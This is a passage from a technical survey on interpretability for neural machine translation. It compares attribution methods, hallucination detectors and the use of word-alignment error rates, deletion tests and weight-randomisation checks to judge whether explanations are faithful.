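|---|---|---|
| Original rule, with signs kept | 50% | 50% |
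| Positive contributions only ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | 71% | 29% |
| Both signs weighted equally ($\alpha = \beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$) | 86% | 14% |

All three rules satisfy conservation. The last rule gives a 50% share to the source word that opposed the token and 36% to the word that supported it. This may be why heat maps with equal settings looked unreasonable. The example covers a single sum, but in a real model the rule applies at every layer.

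Comparing source shares computed with the same rule is safer than relying on any one percentage, but it can still mislead. If the two source words contributed 2 and 0 instead of 5 and −3, the positive-only rule would give a source share of 50% instead of 71%, although the source's net contribution would still be 2. So when the source share changes, the model may be relying more or less on the source, or the source may just contain more or less conflicting evidence.

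A method that doesn't use propagation rules supports one of the training results. *Non-Fluent Synthetic Target-Language Data Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2024) randomly perturbs the source's word vectors many times, measures how much the probability of each output token varies, and compares this with the variation from perturbing the prefix. By this measure, a training method that replaces some target words with random ones made models rely more on the source, as target-side word dropout did in the relevance scores. The agreement is encouraging because the perturbation method measures sensitivity instead of dividing up a logit, but it covers only the direction of the change, not the size of the shares.

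### Do ALTI+ and relevance propagation agree?

ALTI+ also produces source and prefix shares that add up to one, but it explains the decoder's last hidden state instead of a logit. Ferrando and colleagues tested it by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix of a German-to-English model. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score was 3 or less and the original translation had scored at least 20. The source share dropped for these hallucinations, as it did when Voita and colleagues used unrelated prefixes.

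Ferrando and colleagues also applied ALTI+ to a model with 418 million parameters that translates between 100 languages. The source share was much lower when the model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. Translation from Zulu or Xhosa into English didn't show the same drop. They suggest that the model treats a prefix in a language it handles poorly much like a corrupted one, though they say this needs more research. The idea would also fit the steadier source shares that relevance propagation gave for translation into English.

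Relevance propagation and ALTI+ seem to disagree about the source's end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues found that it was the most important source token, but in the ALTI+ analysis its encoder state contributed almost nothing in cross-attention. Both results could be right, because context mixing in the encoder can carry information from that token into other states. The disagreement may also come from the methods' rules for assigning contributions. Relevance propagation, as Voita and colleagues apply it, gives some relevance to the match scores behind the attention weights, so a token can receive relevance for attracting attention even if its value vector is tiny, whereas ALTI+ takes the weights as given.

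A disturbed prefix therefore lowers the source share under each method. There is much less reason to expect the methods to give the same percentage for the same sentence, because the experiments used different models and languages, and Ferrando and colleagues don't compare their shares numerically with those from relevance propagation.

### Do real hallucinations have a low source share?

Inserting a wrong prefix makes the model likely to follow it, so these experiments may not represent hallucinations that arise in other ways. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) perturbed the source instead. The source share, measured with relevance propagation, was about 0.1 higher for the resulting hallucinations than for the original translations, so evidently not every hallucination has a low source share.

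Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, made a more realistic test possible. They trained a German-to-English Transformer, translated sentences it hadn't seen, and picked 3,415 translations that various detectors had marked as suspicious or ranked among the worst. Professional translators then labelled them. They found 2,048 correct translations, 1,073 with less serious errors and 294 hallucinations of three types:

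- **Fully detached (118).** The translation has nothing to do with the source. A sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- **Strongly detached (90).** Part of the content has some connection. A complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became a description of a hotel there.
- **Oscillatory (86).** The translation wrongly repeats words or phrases.

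A high attention weight on the source's end-of-sentence token was a poor warning sign of translation errors, because nearly all the translations it flagged were correct. This makes sense if models often put attention weight on that token when they don't need it elsewhere.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested ALTI+ on this dataset in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*. They calculated the source share of each output token, averaged it over the translation, and treated a low average as a sign of hallucination. They chose ALTI+ over relevance propagation because it takes less computation, so the experiment was not a direct test of Voita and colleagues' relevance propagation method.

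Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, used the shape of the attention weights instead, because hallucinating models often concentrate their attention on a few uninformative tokens. Their detector averages the last layer's weights over all output tokens and compares the result with equal attention to every source token:

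$$s = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left| \pi_i - \frac{1}{n} \right|$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the average weight on source token $i$ and $n$ is the number of source tokens. Four tokens with average weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of 0.6. If the score isn't extreme, the detector instead compares the weights with those from good translations of similar length and averages the distances to the four closest matches.

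The same paper compares this detector with ALTI+ and several others. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation of another kind. Guessing would score 50:

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.3 | 98.2 | 73.8 | 71.4 |
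| Attention, proportion of ignored source words | 79.4 | 95.8 | 77.4 | 59.5 |
| Attention, combined distance detector | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| Average log-probability of the translation | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| Quality estimation by a separate model (CometKiwi) | 87.0 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 |
| Sentence similarity by a separate model (LaBSE) | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

Source share detects fully detached translations very well, nearly matching LaBSE, a model trained to recognise sentences with the same meaning in different languages. It is the worst of the six at detecting strongly detached translations. Dale and colleagues suggest this is because it averages over all tokens. Suppose a normal translation has a source share of 60% throughout, and another has 60% for fifteen tokens and 30% for five invented ones. The second translation's average is still 52.5%, which may fall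 within the normal range.

The precision figures show the same contrast. Dale and colleagues set each detector to catch 90% of the fully detached translations. Of the translations ALTI+ flagged, 67% were fully detached, compared with 31% for log-probability and 70% for LaBSE. When they set the detectors to catch 90% of all hallucinations, precision was 12.5% for ALTI+, 13.9% for log-probability and 25.9% for LaBSE. About 9% of the translations in the dataset are hallucinations, so at that setting ALTI+ was only slightly more precise than flagging every translation.

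The attention detector missed translations that copied the German sentence, because the attention moved along the source in the normal way. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a simple text comparison would catch these. They report similar trends for translation from Romanian and Nepali into English.

These figures also depend on how the dataset was built. Detectors other than ALTI+ selected its translations as suspicious, so it may lack hallucinations that only a low source share would reveal. Hallucinations are also far rarer in ordinary use, at 0.2% to 2% of translations in earlier studies. When ALTI+ catches 90% of the fully detached translations, it wrongly flags 2.15% of the others. If 20 of 10,000 ordinary translations were fully detached and these rates still applied, ALTI+ would catch 18 of them and raise about 215 false alarms. The actual number of false alarms might be lower,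 because ordinary translations should look less suspicious than those in the dataset.

### Choosing a translation with a higher source share

Dale and colleagues also used the source share, measured with ALTI+, to replace bad translations. They generated ten alternatives for each sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network, then kept the one with the highest source share. For comparison, they selected alternatives with LaBSE and with COMET-QE, an earlier quality estimation model. Human annotators checked the results for 200 sentences, 55% of which had originally produced hallucinations. All three methods cut the number of hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. LaBSE did slightly better than the other two, which did not differ significantly, although COMET-QE left fewer errors of other kinds than ALTI+.

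Selecting for a higher source share led to better translations, which is evidence that the share is related to translation quality. But much of the improvement may come simply from generating alternatives, and the annotators didn't assess a randomly chosen alternative for comparison. For sentences that the model had already translated correctly, selection by ALTI+ slightly lowered the average score on COMET, an automatic measure of quality, from 0.27 to 0.25.

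### Newer evidence, from translation to summaries

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, examined all six decoder layers on the same German-to-English dataset. For fully detached translations, a measure of attention concentration had an area under the curve of over 93 in the second to fifth layers, but only 58 in the first and 75 in the last. The last figure is well below the 96 that Guerreiro and colleagues report for a similar measure in that layer. The newer measure also accounts for the distance between source tokens and is calculated separately at each output step, which may explain the difference.

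The paper's best detector for fully detached translations scored 95.7 and checks whether the same source token gets the most attention at every step. The same token nearly always did in these translations, while in correct ones the focus moved around the source. The paper describes evenly spread attention as the warning sign, but its measurements show more concentrated attention in hallucinations (0.296 against 0.249).

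Onyshchuk and colleagues then tested whether the concentration measure could identify which of 1,116 news summaries misrepresent the article. It reached a balanced accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 72.1% for a model trained to check facts. That figure is probably optimistic, because they chose the detection threshold on the same summaries. When they trained a classifier on attention measurements from one set of summaries and tested it on another, it scored 44.2%, worse than guessing.

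They explain the poor result by distinguishing a model that stops drawing on its source from one that draws on the right passage but misrepresents it. If an article says that profits fell and the summary says they rose, the model may still have attended to the right sentence. The experiment doesn't prove that this is the cause, but the same reasoning applies to source shares. The word "rose" could get most of its relevance from the source and still be wrong.

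A large language model used for translation usually has no separate encoder, so it has no cross-attention for these detectors to use. Its source text, instructions and earlier output form one sequence. Relevance propagation could still divide a logit among the three. However, the German-to-English detection figures come from a model with about 77 million parameters, and Guerreiro and colleagues list the lack of tests on models built from large pretrained language models as a limitation. Their results don't show what source share would be suspiciously low in such a model, or whether a low share would reveal invented words in a speech transcript.

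## Do the scores match human word alignments, and does a match validate them?

Nobody knows the correct source share for a translation, or the correct attribution map. A common substitute is a word alignment, in which people who know both languages mark which source words correspond to which translated words. Attribution maps often match these alignments better than attention maps do. But a match is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method can produce a good alignment without using the translation model.

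### Alignment error rate

Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define a word alignment as a set of links, each joining a position in the source to a position in the translation. A word can have several links or none. Och and Ney warn that correspondence between words is subjective, especially in idioms, free translations and function words that one language leaves out. Annotators therefore often mark some links as sure and others as possible.

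Alignment error rate (AER) compares a method's links $A$ with the sure links $S$ and with the larger set $P$, which contains both the sure and the possible links:

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

The vertical bars denote the number of links in a set. A method loses points for missing a sure link or for proposing a link outside $P$, but not for omitting a possible one. Papers usually report AER as a percentage, and lower is better.

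In aligning "She does not sleep" with its German translation "Sie schläft nicht", annotators might mark She–Sie, sleep–schläft and not–nicht as sure links and does–schläft as a possible one. If a method links "schläft" to "does" and gets the other two words right, two of its three links are sure and all three are in $P$, so its AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 17%. If the annotators had not marked does–schläft as possible, the same map would have an AER of 1 − (2 + 2)/(3 + 3), or 33%.

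### From scores to links

Researchers usually turn a map into an alignment by linking each output word to the source word with the highest score. This discards most of the map. The top-scoring source word gets the same link whether it has 98% of the attention or 40%, and any scores for the prefix are ignored.

The procedure also gives every output word exactly one link. If a model translates "the day after tomorrow" as "übermorgen" and the annotators mark all four links as sure, the best possible map finds only one of them and has an AER of 60%. One remedy is to combine the links from two models that translate in opposite directions. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) reports that, for a gradient method tested on German and English, this reduced the AER from 36.4% and 43.0% to 29.0%. However, the combined alignment doesn't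 describe either model.

Human alignments also belong to a particular translation, normally a reference written by a person. Researchers therefore feed the reference to the model one word at a time and compute scores for each word, even where the model would have chosen a different one. This puts attention at a disadvantage because, as Ding, Xu and Koehn point out, a model computes its attention weights before it picks a word, so the weights are the same whichever word comes next. An attribution method can instead explain the probability the model assigns to the reference word.

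### Results on reference translations

Xintong Li, Guanlin Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with prediction difference, the drop in a target word's probability when one source word is removed. In their German-to-English Transformer, prediction difference had an AER of 42.8%, while attention had 54.0% in the fourth layer and 94.0% in the sixth. Even the fourth layer did slightly worse than a simple statistic that doesn't use the model and is based on how often two words occur in the same sentence pairs, which had an AER of 53.0%. From Chinese to English, prediction difference had an AER of 41.8% and the best attention layer 45.2%.

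They also compared ways to replace the missing word. Replacing its vector with zeros gave an AER of 41.77% on the Chinese data, and averaging over 50 random words gave 41.73%. The choice made little difference here, possibly because the model was already trained with zeroed values through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

Ding, Xu and Koehn used gradient × input, summed over each word's vector. On a German-to-English Transformer, this had an alignment error rate (AER) of 77.7%, much worse than attention's 53.4%. They then added random noise to the word vectors 30 times and averaged the scores, a technique called SmoothGrad, which lowered the AER to 36.4%. Averaging attention weights over noisy inputs in the same way gave 55.8%, so smoothing alone doesn't explain the improvement. They chose the amount of noise using 30 of the 508 German test sentences, which slightly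 favours their method on that language pair.

Two further papers started from the attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the size of the vector it applies to. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, set the weights on the source's end-of-sentence token and final punctuation mark to zero. The table gives the German-to-English results for all four papers:

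| Work | Alternative to attention | AER, attention | AER, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xintong Li and colleagues | Prediction difference | 54.0% | 42.8% |
| Ding, Xu and Koehn | Gradient × input | 53.4% | 77.7% |
| Ding, Xu and Koehn | Gradient × input with SmoothGrad | 53.4% | 36.4% |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Weight times vector size | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Weights with final tokens masked | 47.7% | 39.3% |

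The attention figures are for the best layer, except those from Ding, Xu and Koehn, who used the last layer. Identifying the best layer requires human alignments to check against, so the best-layer figures somewhat overstate how well attention aligns words.

Statistical aligners, which use a large collection of translated sentences to learn which words tend to translate each other, offer a comparison. On the same German-English data, *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) reports an AER of 28.4% for fast_align and 21.0% for GIZA++. Both error rates are lower than those of every method in the table.

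The alignment error rate (AER) also depends on the type of model. With SmoothGrad, Ding, Xu and Koehn got an AER of 27.3% from a convolutional translation model, 31.4% from an LSTM and 36.4% from a Transformer. AER therefore measures the model and the method together. They name three sources of error that they can't separate: the model's failure to learn the alignment, the method's failure to recover it, and the ambiguity of alignment itself.

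### Results on the model's own translations

The gap between attention and attribution can change when the model explains its own words. These are Ding, Xu and Koehn's figures for Transformers:

| Language pair | Attention, reference | Attention, own translation | SmoothGrad, reference | SmoothGrad, own translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 53.4% | 50.2% | 36.4% | 26.6% |
| English to French | 48.1% | 50.4% | 29.7% | 30.0% |
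| Romanian to English | 51.6% | 44.9% | 41.2% | 30.0% |

They suggest that a model behaves less erratically on output it is confident about, and that machine translations are more literal and so easier to align. However, they had no human alignments for the model's own translations, so the figures for those translations measure agreement with the output of another program, fast_align.

Xintong Li and colleagues aligned their model's translations of 200 Chinese sentences by hand. On these, prediction difference had an AER of 20.4% and fast_align 25.2%. On the reference translations, fast_align had the lower AER, at 36.6% against 41.8%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the sentences differ, but the order of the methods reversed. A ranking based on reference translations may therefore not hold for the model's own translations, which are the ones people want explained.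 The researchers didn't test attention on the model's translations.

### Bad alignment, good explanation?

Some researchers doubted early on that attention and alignment should match. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that attention doesn't play the role that word alignment played in older translation systems. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, asked whether the differences between attention and alignment were errors or desirable behaviour.

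Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that many alignment errors are desirable. In their best layer, 60.6% of the errors came from output words that attended mostly to the end-of-sentence token or final punctuation mark. In their main example, a perturbation test like the one in the previous section showed that the model relied heavily on the prefix to predict "gentlemen" after "ladies and". Attention at that step went largely to the final tokens, whose short value vectors add little. Across the test set, 49% of prepositions and similar words aligned to the final tokens, compared with only 7% of numerals, which have to come from the source.

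They conclude that attention aligns words badly yet largely explains the model's predictions. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that attention on the final tokens indicates how much the model uses the source. They examined this in detail for one sentence and didn't test whether the source word with the highest weight mattered most. Still, AER can count an informative part of a map as an error. When they masked the final tokens, AER fell by 8.4 percentage points, but the map no longer showed where the model had made little use of the source.

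### How a faithful map can score badly

The prefix creates the same problem for attribution maps. Xintong Li and colleagues give the translation "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", in which "a" has no counterpart in the Chinese. The procedure requires a source word, so prediction difference linked "a" to the Chinese for "navigator", although the prefix word "is" had a larger effect. Any source word would have counted as an error. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, note that AER can't assess explanations of such words, and propose measuring fidelity to the model's behaviour instead.

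Xintong Li and colleagues found that for about 30% of output words, the most influential prefix word had more effect than any source word. On the German data, prediction difference had an alignment error rate (AER) of 65.2% for these words and 33.9% for the rest. But fast_align also did worse on them, at 38.5% against 22.6%, so part of the gap is due to these words being harder to align.

A faithful map can also differ from the human alignment when the model relies on a different source word. In "She does not sleep", suppose the model has produced "Sie", which can mean "she", "they" or the polite "you", and must choose between "schläft" (she sleeps) and "schlafen" (they sleep). The source word "sleep" doesn't help, because both verbs mean "sleep". The model might well rely on "does", because "they" would need "do". A faithful map of the difference between the two verbs' logits would then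 link "schläft" to "does" and get the AER of 17% or 33% calculated earlier.

A faithful map may also highlight a word that counted against the output. In an example from Ding, Xu and Koehn, a method that uses the absolute size of the gradient gave the German "nur" (only) a high score for "should", while their own method gave it a large negative score. Both scores indicate that "nur" had a strong influence, but only the signed score keeps it out of the alignment. Ding, Xu and Koehn say that unsigned scores are sufficient for analysing errors but don't suit word alignment.

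### How an unfaithful map can score well

The statistical aligners fast_align and GIZA++ are the clearest example. Neither runs the translation model, so their links can't show which inputs it used. If the model ignored the source and predicted a word from the prefix alone, the aligners would still link that word to its counterpart. Yet judged by AER alone, they would explain the German-to-English Transformers better than any of the attribution methods.

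Attention can match human alignments well for a similar reason. Kobayashi and colleagues found that when their model had just read "a" and was about to write "student", early decoder layers attended to "ein" (a) and later ones to "Schüler" (student). So they tried linking each word to the attention at the next step, when the word enters the decoder as input. The best layer's AER fell from 47.7% to 29.8% for attention weights, and from 41.4% to 25.0% for weights corrected for vector size. But the model computes the next step's weights after it has chosen the word, so they can't have influenced the choice and are a worse explanation of it, even though they match human alignments better. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used the current step's attention in their analysis for much the same reason.

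Xintong Li and colleagues also trained a separate component to align words from their Transformer's hidden states, using fast_align's links as the correct answers. On the reference translations it beat prediction difference, with an AER of 39.3% for German and 38.9% for Chinese. On the hand-aligned translations it did much worse, with an AER of 29.8% against 20.4% for prediction difference. They warn against using the component to understand the model, because its links reflect what it learned from fast_align.

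### When a match is evidence

Alignment can still expose a bad method when we have independent reason to think the model used a particular word. If a model correctly copies an unusual name like "Burtone", the name must have come from the source, so a map that gives it a negligible score at that step has missed a word the model used. Numbers and rare technical terms offer similar checks. The 77.7% AER of unsmoothed gradient × input on the Transformer is therefore reason to suspect the method, since the model is unlikely to have ignored the corresponding word so often.

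Passing such a check proves much less, because a bilingual dictionary would pass it too. AER also can't show which of two fairly good methods is more faithful, because nobody knows what AER a perfectly faithful map of a real model would have. Suppose each output word has one sure link, and the model legitimately relied most on some other source word in 30% of cases. A perfectly faithful map would then have an AER of 30%, and a method with an AER of 20% would be less faithful despite its better score.

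Xintong Li and colleagues offer some evidence that alignment errors are related to the model's predictions. When prediction difference correctly aligned a word in the Chinese-to-English references, the model's top prediction differed from that word 34.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% when the alignment was wrong. They conclude that alignment errors contribute to translation errors. The influence may also run the other way, because when the model's top prediction is a different word, the attribution is for a word the model would not have produced. Some words may also be hard both to align and to translate.

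Ding, Xu and Koehn themselves suggest that researchers avoid using word alignment to benchmark attribution methods, and recommend tasks with clearer answers, such as subject-verb agreement. Nourbakhsh and colleagues say that human alignments only approximate how a translation is produced and may not reflect how information flows inside a modern model.

### When alignment is the goal

Users who only want to know which words correspond don't need the scores to show what the model relied on. A translator checking a draft, for example, may want to see the source word behind each translated word. Alignments also help to build bilingual dictionaries and to insert required terminology. For these uses, AER measures roughly the right thing. Attribution methods have the practical advantage that they can align each word while the translation is still in progress, whereas GIZA++ and fast_align normally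 work on finished sentences.

Newer methods can align the words of two complete sentences without attribution. *TransAlign* (Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš, 2025) passes the source and the translation separately through the encoder of NLLB, a multilingual translation model, and links words whose final encoder states are similar. The decoder never runs, so the links can't explain a translation decision. Without training on alignments, the method had an alignment error rate (AER) of 17.7% for English and German, 6.8% for English and French, and 43.2% for English and Japanese. It was the best of three aligners on four of eight language pairs, and on six when common function words were left out.

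Ebing and colleagues use the links to transfer labels. They translate a text into English, have an English model label names and other items, and use the alignment to transfer the labels back to the original text. Over two tasks and 28 languages, their aligner, TransAlign, reached an average F1 of 78.3, compared with 76.8 for AccAlign, the closest rival. But a lower AER didn't always mean better label transfer. AccAlign had the lower AER for Chinese and German, yet TransAlign transferred labels more accurately in both languages on one of the tasks. AER counts every word equally, while label transfer depends mainly on names and other content words.

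## Does removing what scores highly change the output?

Changing the input is a more direct test of a map than comparing the map with human alignments. If the highest-scoring words mattered, removing them should change the output more than removing other words would. Researchers also test hidden states this way.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes words one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the quantity being explained after each step. An insertion test starts with every word missing and restores them in the same order. With a good ranking, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early. Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it, which is roughly its average height.

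Suppose a model translates "She sleeps now" into German and gives "schläft" (sleeps) a probability of 0.90. With invented probabilities for the damaged sentences, two opposite rankings of the source words do as follows:

| Ranking | Deletion | Average | Insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeps, She, now | 0.90, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.59 |
| now, She, sleeps | 0.90, 0.85, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.31 |

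The ranking that starts with "sleeps" is better on both tests, since lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same idea to a fixed set of highlighted words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed both measures for a benchmark of text classification and question answering. Following the definitions in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), with $p(x)$ for the model's confidence on the full input $x$ and $r$ for the highlighted words,

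$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the input without the highlighted words. If a map highlights only "sleeps", its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. If it highlights only "now", its comprehensiveness is 0.05 and its sufficiency is 0.80. A good map has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because a low value means that the highlighted words are enough on their own.

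With a sequence-to-sequence model, the tester can either keep the prefix fixed and measure one token's probability, or let the model generate a new output and measure how much worse it is.

### Removing words from a translation

In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) used integrated gradients to score every source word for every output word, with a baseline of zero vectors and 300 steps along the path. They added up each source word's scores over the whole translation, damaged up to five of the top-ranked words in each sentence, ran the model again on the damaged sentences, and measured the loss of BLEU.

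They compared this ranking with the last layer's cross-attention and with three simple baselines: content words such as nouns and verbs, words frequent in the training data, and random words. They damaged the chosen words by deleting them, replacing their vectors with zeros, or swapping them for other words of the same part of speech. In a Chinese-to-English Transformer, damaging the words ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered BLEU the most under all three methods. With five words damaged, BLEU fell over 4 points further than with random words and about 1 point further than with attention. Damaging content words or frequent words lowered BLEU only slightly more than damaging random ones.

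Integrated gradients also beat attention in a recurrent model and in translation between English and Chinese, French or Japanese, in both directions. This is good evidence that integrated gradients give a better ranking than attention. Attention was still much better than chance.

A drop in BLEU doesn't show whether the map for a particular output word is correct, though. If "dog" is removed from the source, the new translation will probably lack "chien", and BLEU will fall because the reference contains it. So methods score well for finding words whose content matters to the whole sentence. He and colleagues also used attention as a stand-in for Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method, on the grounds that the two give very similar scores, so they didn't compare integrated gradients with that method directly.

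In a further experiment, He and colleagues used the scores to detect source words that the model had failed to translate properly. At the most generous of three cut-offs, integrated gradients had an F1 of 0.34, which is well above attention's 0.12 but still too inaccurate to rely on.

### Nearly identical maps for a summary

Tuckey and colleagues tested LRP on a recurrent encoder-decoder that summarised news articles of up to 400 words. They applied Arras and colleagues' signal rule to both the gates and attention, so the attention weights received no relevance. For each article, they computed a relevance map for each of the first 50 summary words.

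The 50 maps for an article were almost identical, although the attention weights changed drastically from word to word. Discarding the relevance that reached the encoder through attention hardly changed the maps. Tuckey and colleagues suggest that the decoder got most of its information from the encoder by another route and that attention made only small adjustments. Another possibility is that the propagation rules underestimated attention's contribution. Replacing the attention weights with equal ones and checking whether the summary changed would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

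Tuckey and colleagues then ran a deletion test. They averaged the absolute relevance of each word over the 50 maps, which seemed to work better than the other averaging methods they tried, and deleted either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked words. For an article about a plane crash, deleting the top 7% made the model repeat the unknown-word token, while after deleting the bottom 7% it still produced a readable summary. For another article, the two deletions had much more similar effects. They don't report how often each result occurred.

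The crash article's map passed the test, although it had looked wrong to the researchers because it didn't highlight "video", a prominent word in the summary. Neither article's map looked better than the other's, so they warn that people can't tell which maps to trust by looking at them. They consider checking a map at least as important as computing it. However, their test checked an average of 50 maps, so it can't validate the map for any single word of the summary.

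### Damaged inputs

Critics of deletion tests point out that a sentence with missing words is unlike the model's training data. The output may change because the input is strange, even if the missing words weren't important. Comparing the result with that of random deletion partly addresses this objection, because random deletion also produces strange inputs. But losing a verb may make a sentence stranger than losing a comma, so the comparison isn't always fair.

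Some researchers use less unusual replacements. For example, He and colleagues swapped words for others of the same part of speech. The speech models that Fucci and colleagues explained had seen masked recordings in training. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) describes a stricter test called ROAR, which trains a new model on the damaged inputs. This makes the damage familiar to the model, but each test needs a full training run. The new model may also learn to use words that the original ignored, so the test doesn't measure only what the original model used.

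*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that testing a model on damaged inputs can be misleading. The researchers added a component that detects missing words and changes the model's answer when it finds them. On a dataset of medical evidence, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 on complete texts stayed at 58.2. Attention scored only 0.13 without the component. Ordinary models don't contain such a component, but the experiment shows that these scores can depend on how a model handles damaged text as well as on which words a map highlights.

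### Redundant words

Comprehensiveness can miss redundant words, just as leave-one-out scores can. If the probability of an output is 0.9 with either of two source words and 0.1 with neither, each word's comprehensiveness is 0. Its sufficiency is also 0, which is the best possible result, because the word alone keeps the probability at 0.9. If the model instead needs both words, removing either one lowers the probability to 0.1, but neither is sufficient alone. Reporting both measures, or both deletion and insertion curves, makes these cases easier to tell apart.

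He et al. tested a removal method that ranked source words by how much BLEU fell when each was zeroed on its own. This method did better than integrated gradients when only the top-ranked word was damaged, but worse when two or more were. The effect of removing a word by itself evidently doesn't predict its effect well when other words are missing too.

### Do the tests favour removal methods?

A method that scores words by removing them has an advantage in a test that also removes words. When the test in He and colleagues' experiment removed only one word, the removal method was almost certain to do best, because it had scored words by the same loss of BLEU that the test measured. It also used the reference translation, which integrated gradients didn't.

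The advantage can disappear when the test removes many words, as it did in that experiment and in You and colleagues' deletion tests on BERT. Methods that don't remove words can have a similar advantage. For example, integrated gradients used a sentence of zero vectors as its baseline, which resembles the inputs in the zeroing test. Reassuringly, it also performed best when He and colleagues deleted or replaced words.

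### Randomising the model's weights

Another check changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. They randomised the layers cumulatively in one version and one at a time in another. If the map stays the same, it gives little information about what the network learned. For the linear function $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so randomising the weights changes the explanation.

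A related test in the same paper checks whether a model trained on shuffled labels produces different maps from the original model. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that discards negative gradients, was one of the methods found to be insensitive to the model or its training data.

Sixt and colleagues extended the check to relevance propagation in three image classifiers. Several rules failed, including the positive-only rule ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$), a common variant that doubles positive contributions and subtracts negative ones, and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which often uses the positive-only rule. Randomizing the later layers hardly changed their maps, although those layers determine the network's answer. DeepLIFT passed, and the original LRP rule, which keeps the signs, didn't have this problem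 either. In these networks, the original rule is equivalent to gradient × input.

The positive-only rule fails because repeated averaging erases the difference between starting points. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. Three layers down, the split is 58% to 42% if all the relevance starts at the first neuron, and 56% to 44% if it all starts at the second. After six layers, they differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The map then depends mainly on the lower layers and hardly at all on which output we are explaining. Negative shares can preserve the difference between starting points.

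Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. On a measure of image similarity where 1 means identical, the two maps scored close to 1 for the failing methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. With the positive-only rule, the map for "Persian cat" was almost the same as the one for "King Charles spaniel".

This matters for translation because Voita and colleagues used the positive-only rule to calculate source and prefix shares. The shares changed with the prefix, but a new prefix also changes the hidden states that determine how each layer divides relevance. A more direct check would compare the shares for two candidate tokens, such as "votre" and "ton", after the same prefix. Sixt and colleagues tested only image networks, so it isn't clear how serious the problem is in a translation Transformer. Their proof also doesn't explain Tuckey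 and colleagues' identical maps, because those maps came from a rule that keeps negative contributions.

Passing the check is only weak evidence for a method. Gradient × input changes with the weights, yet it did badly in several of the tests described earlier. Whether a method fails can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that contain both a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. On such tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed, as did plain gradients. If an image contains only one object, a trained and a random network might both produce maps of its outline.

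### Ranking attention heads in a translation encoder

LRP can also score components inside a model. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues calculated how much each of the 48 encoder heads contributed to the logit of the model's top-ranked token. Their models translated English into Russian, German or French. In every layer, a few heads scored far higher than the rest.

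Many of the top heads had recognisable roles, such as attending to the next or previous word, or linking a verb to its subject. More relevant heads also tended to have higher confidence, the average of a head's largest attention weight. The main exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence and attended to rare words. In the models trained on film subtitles, it attended most to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon word.

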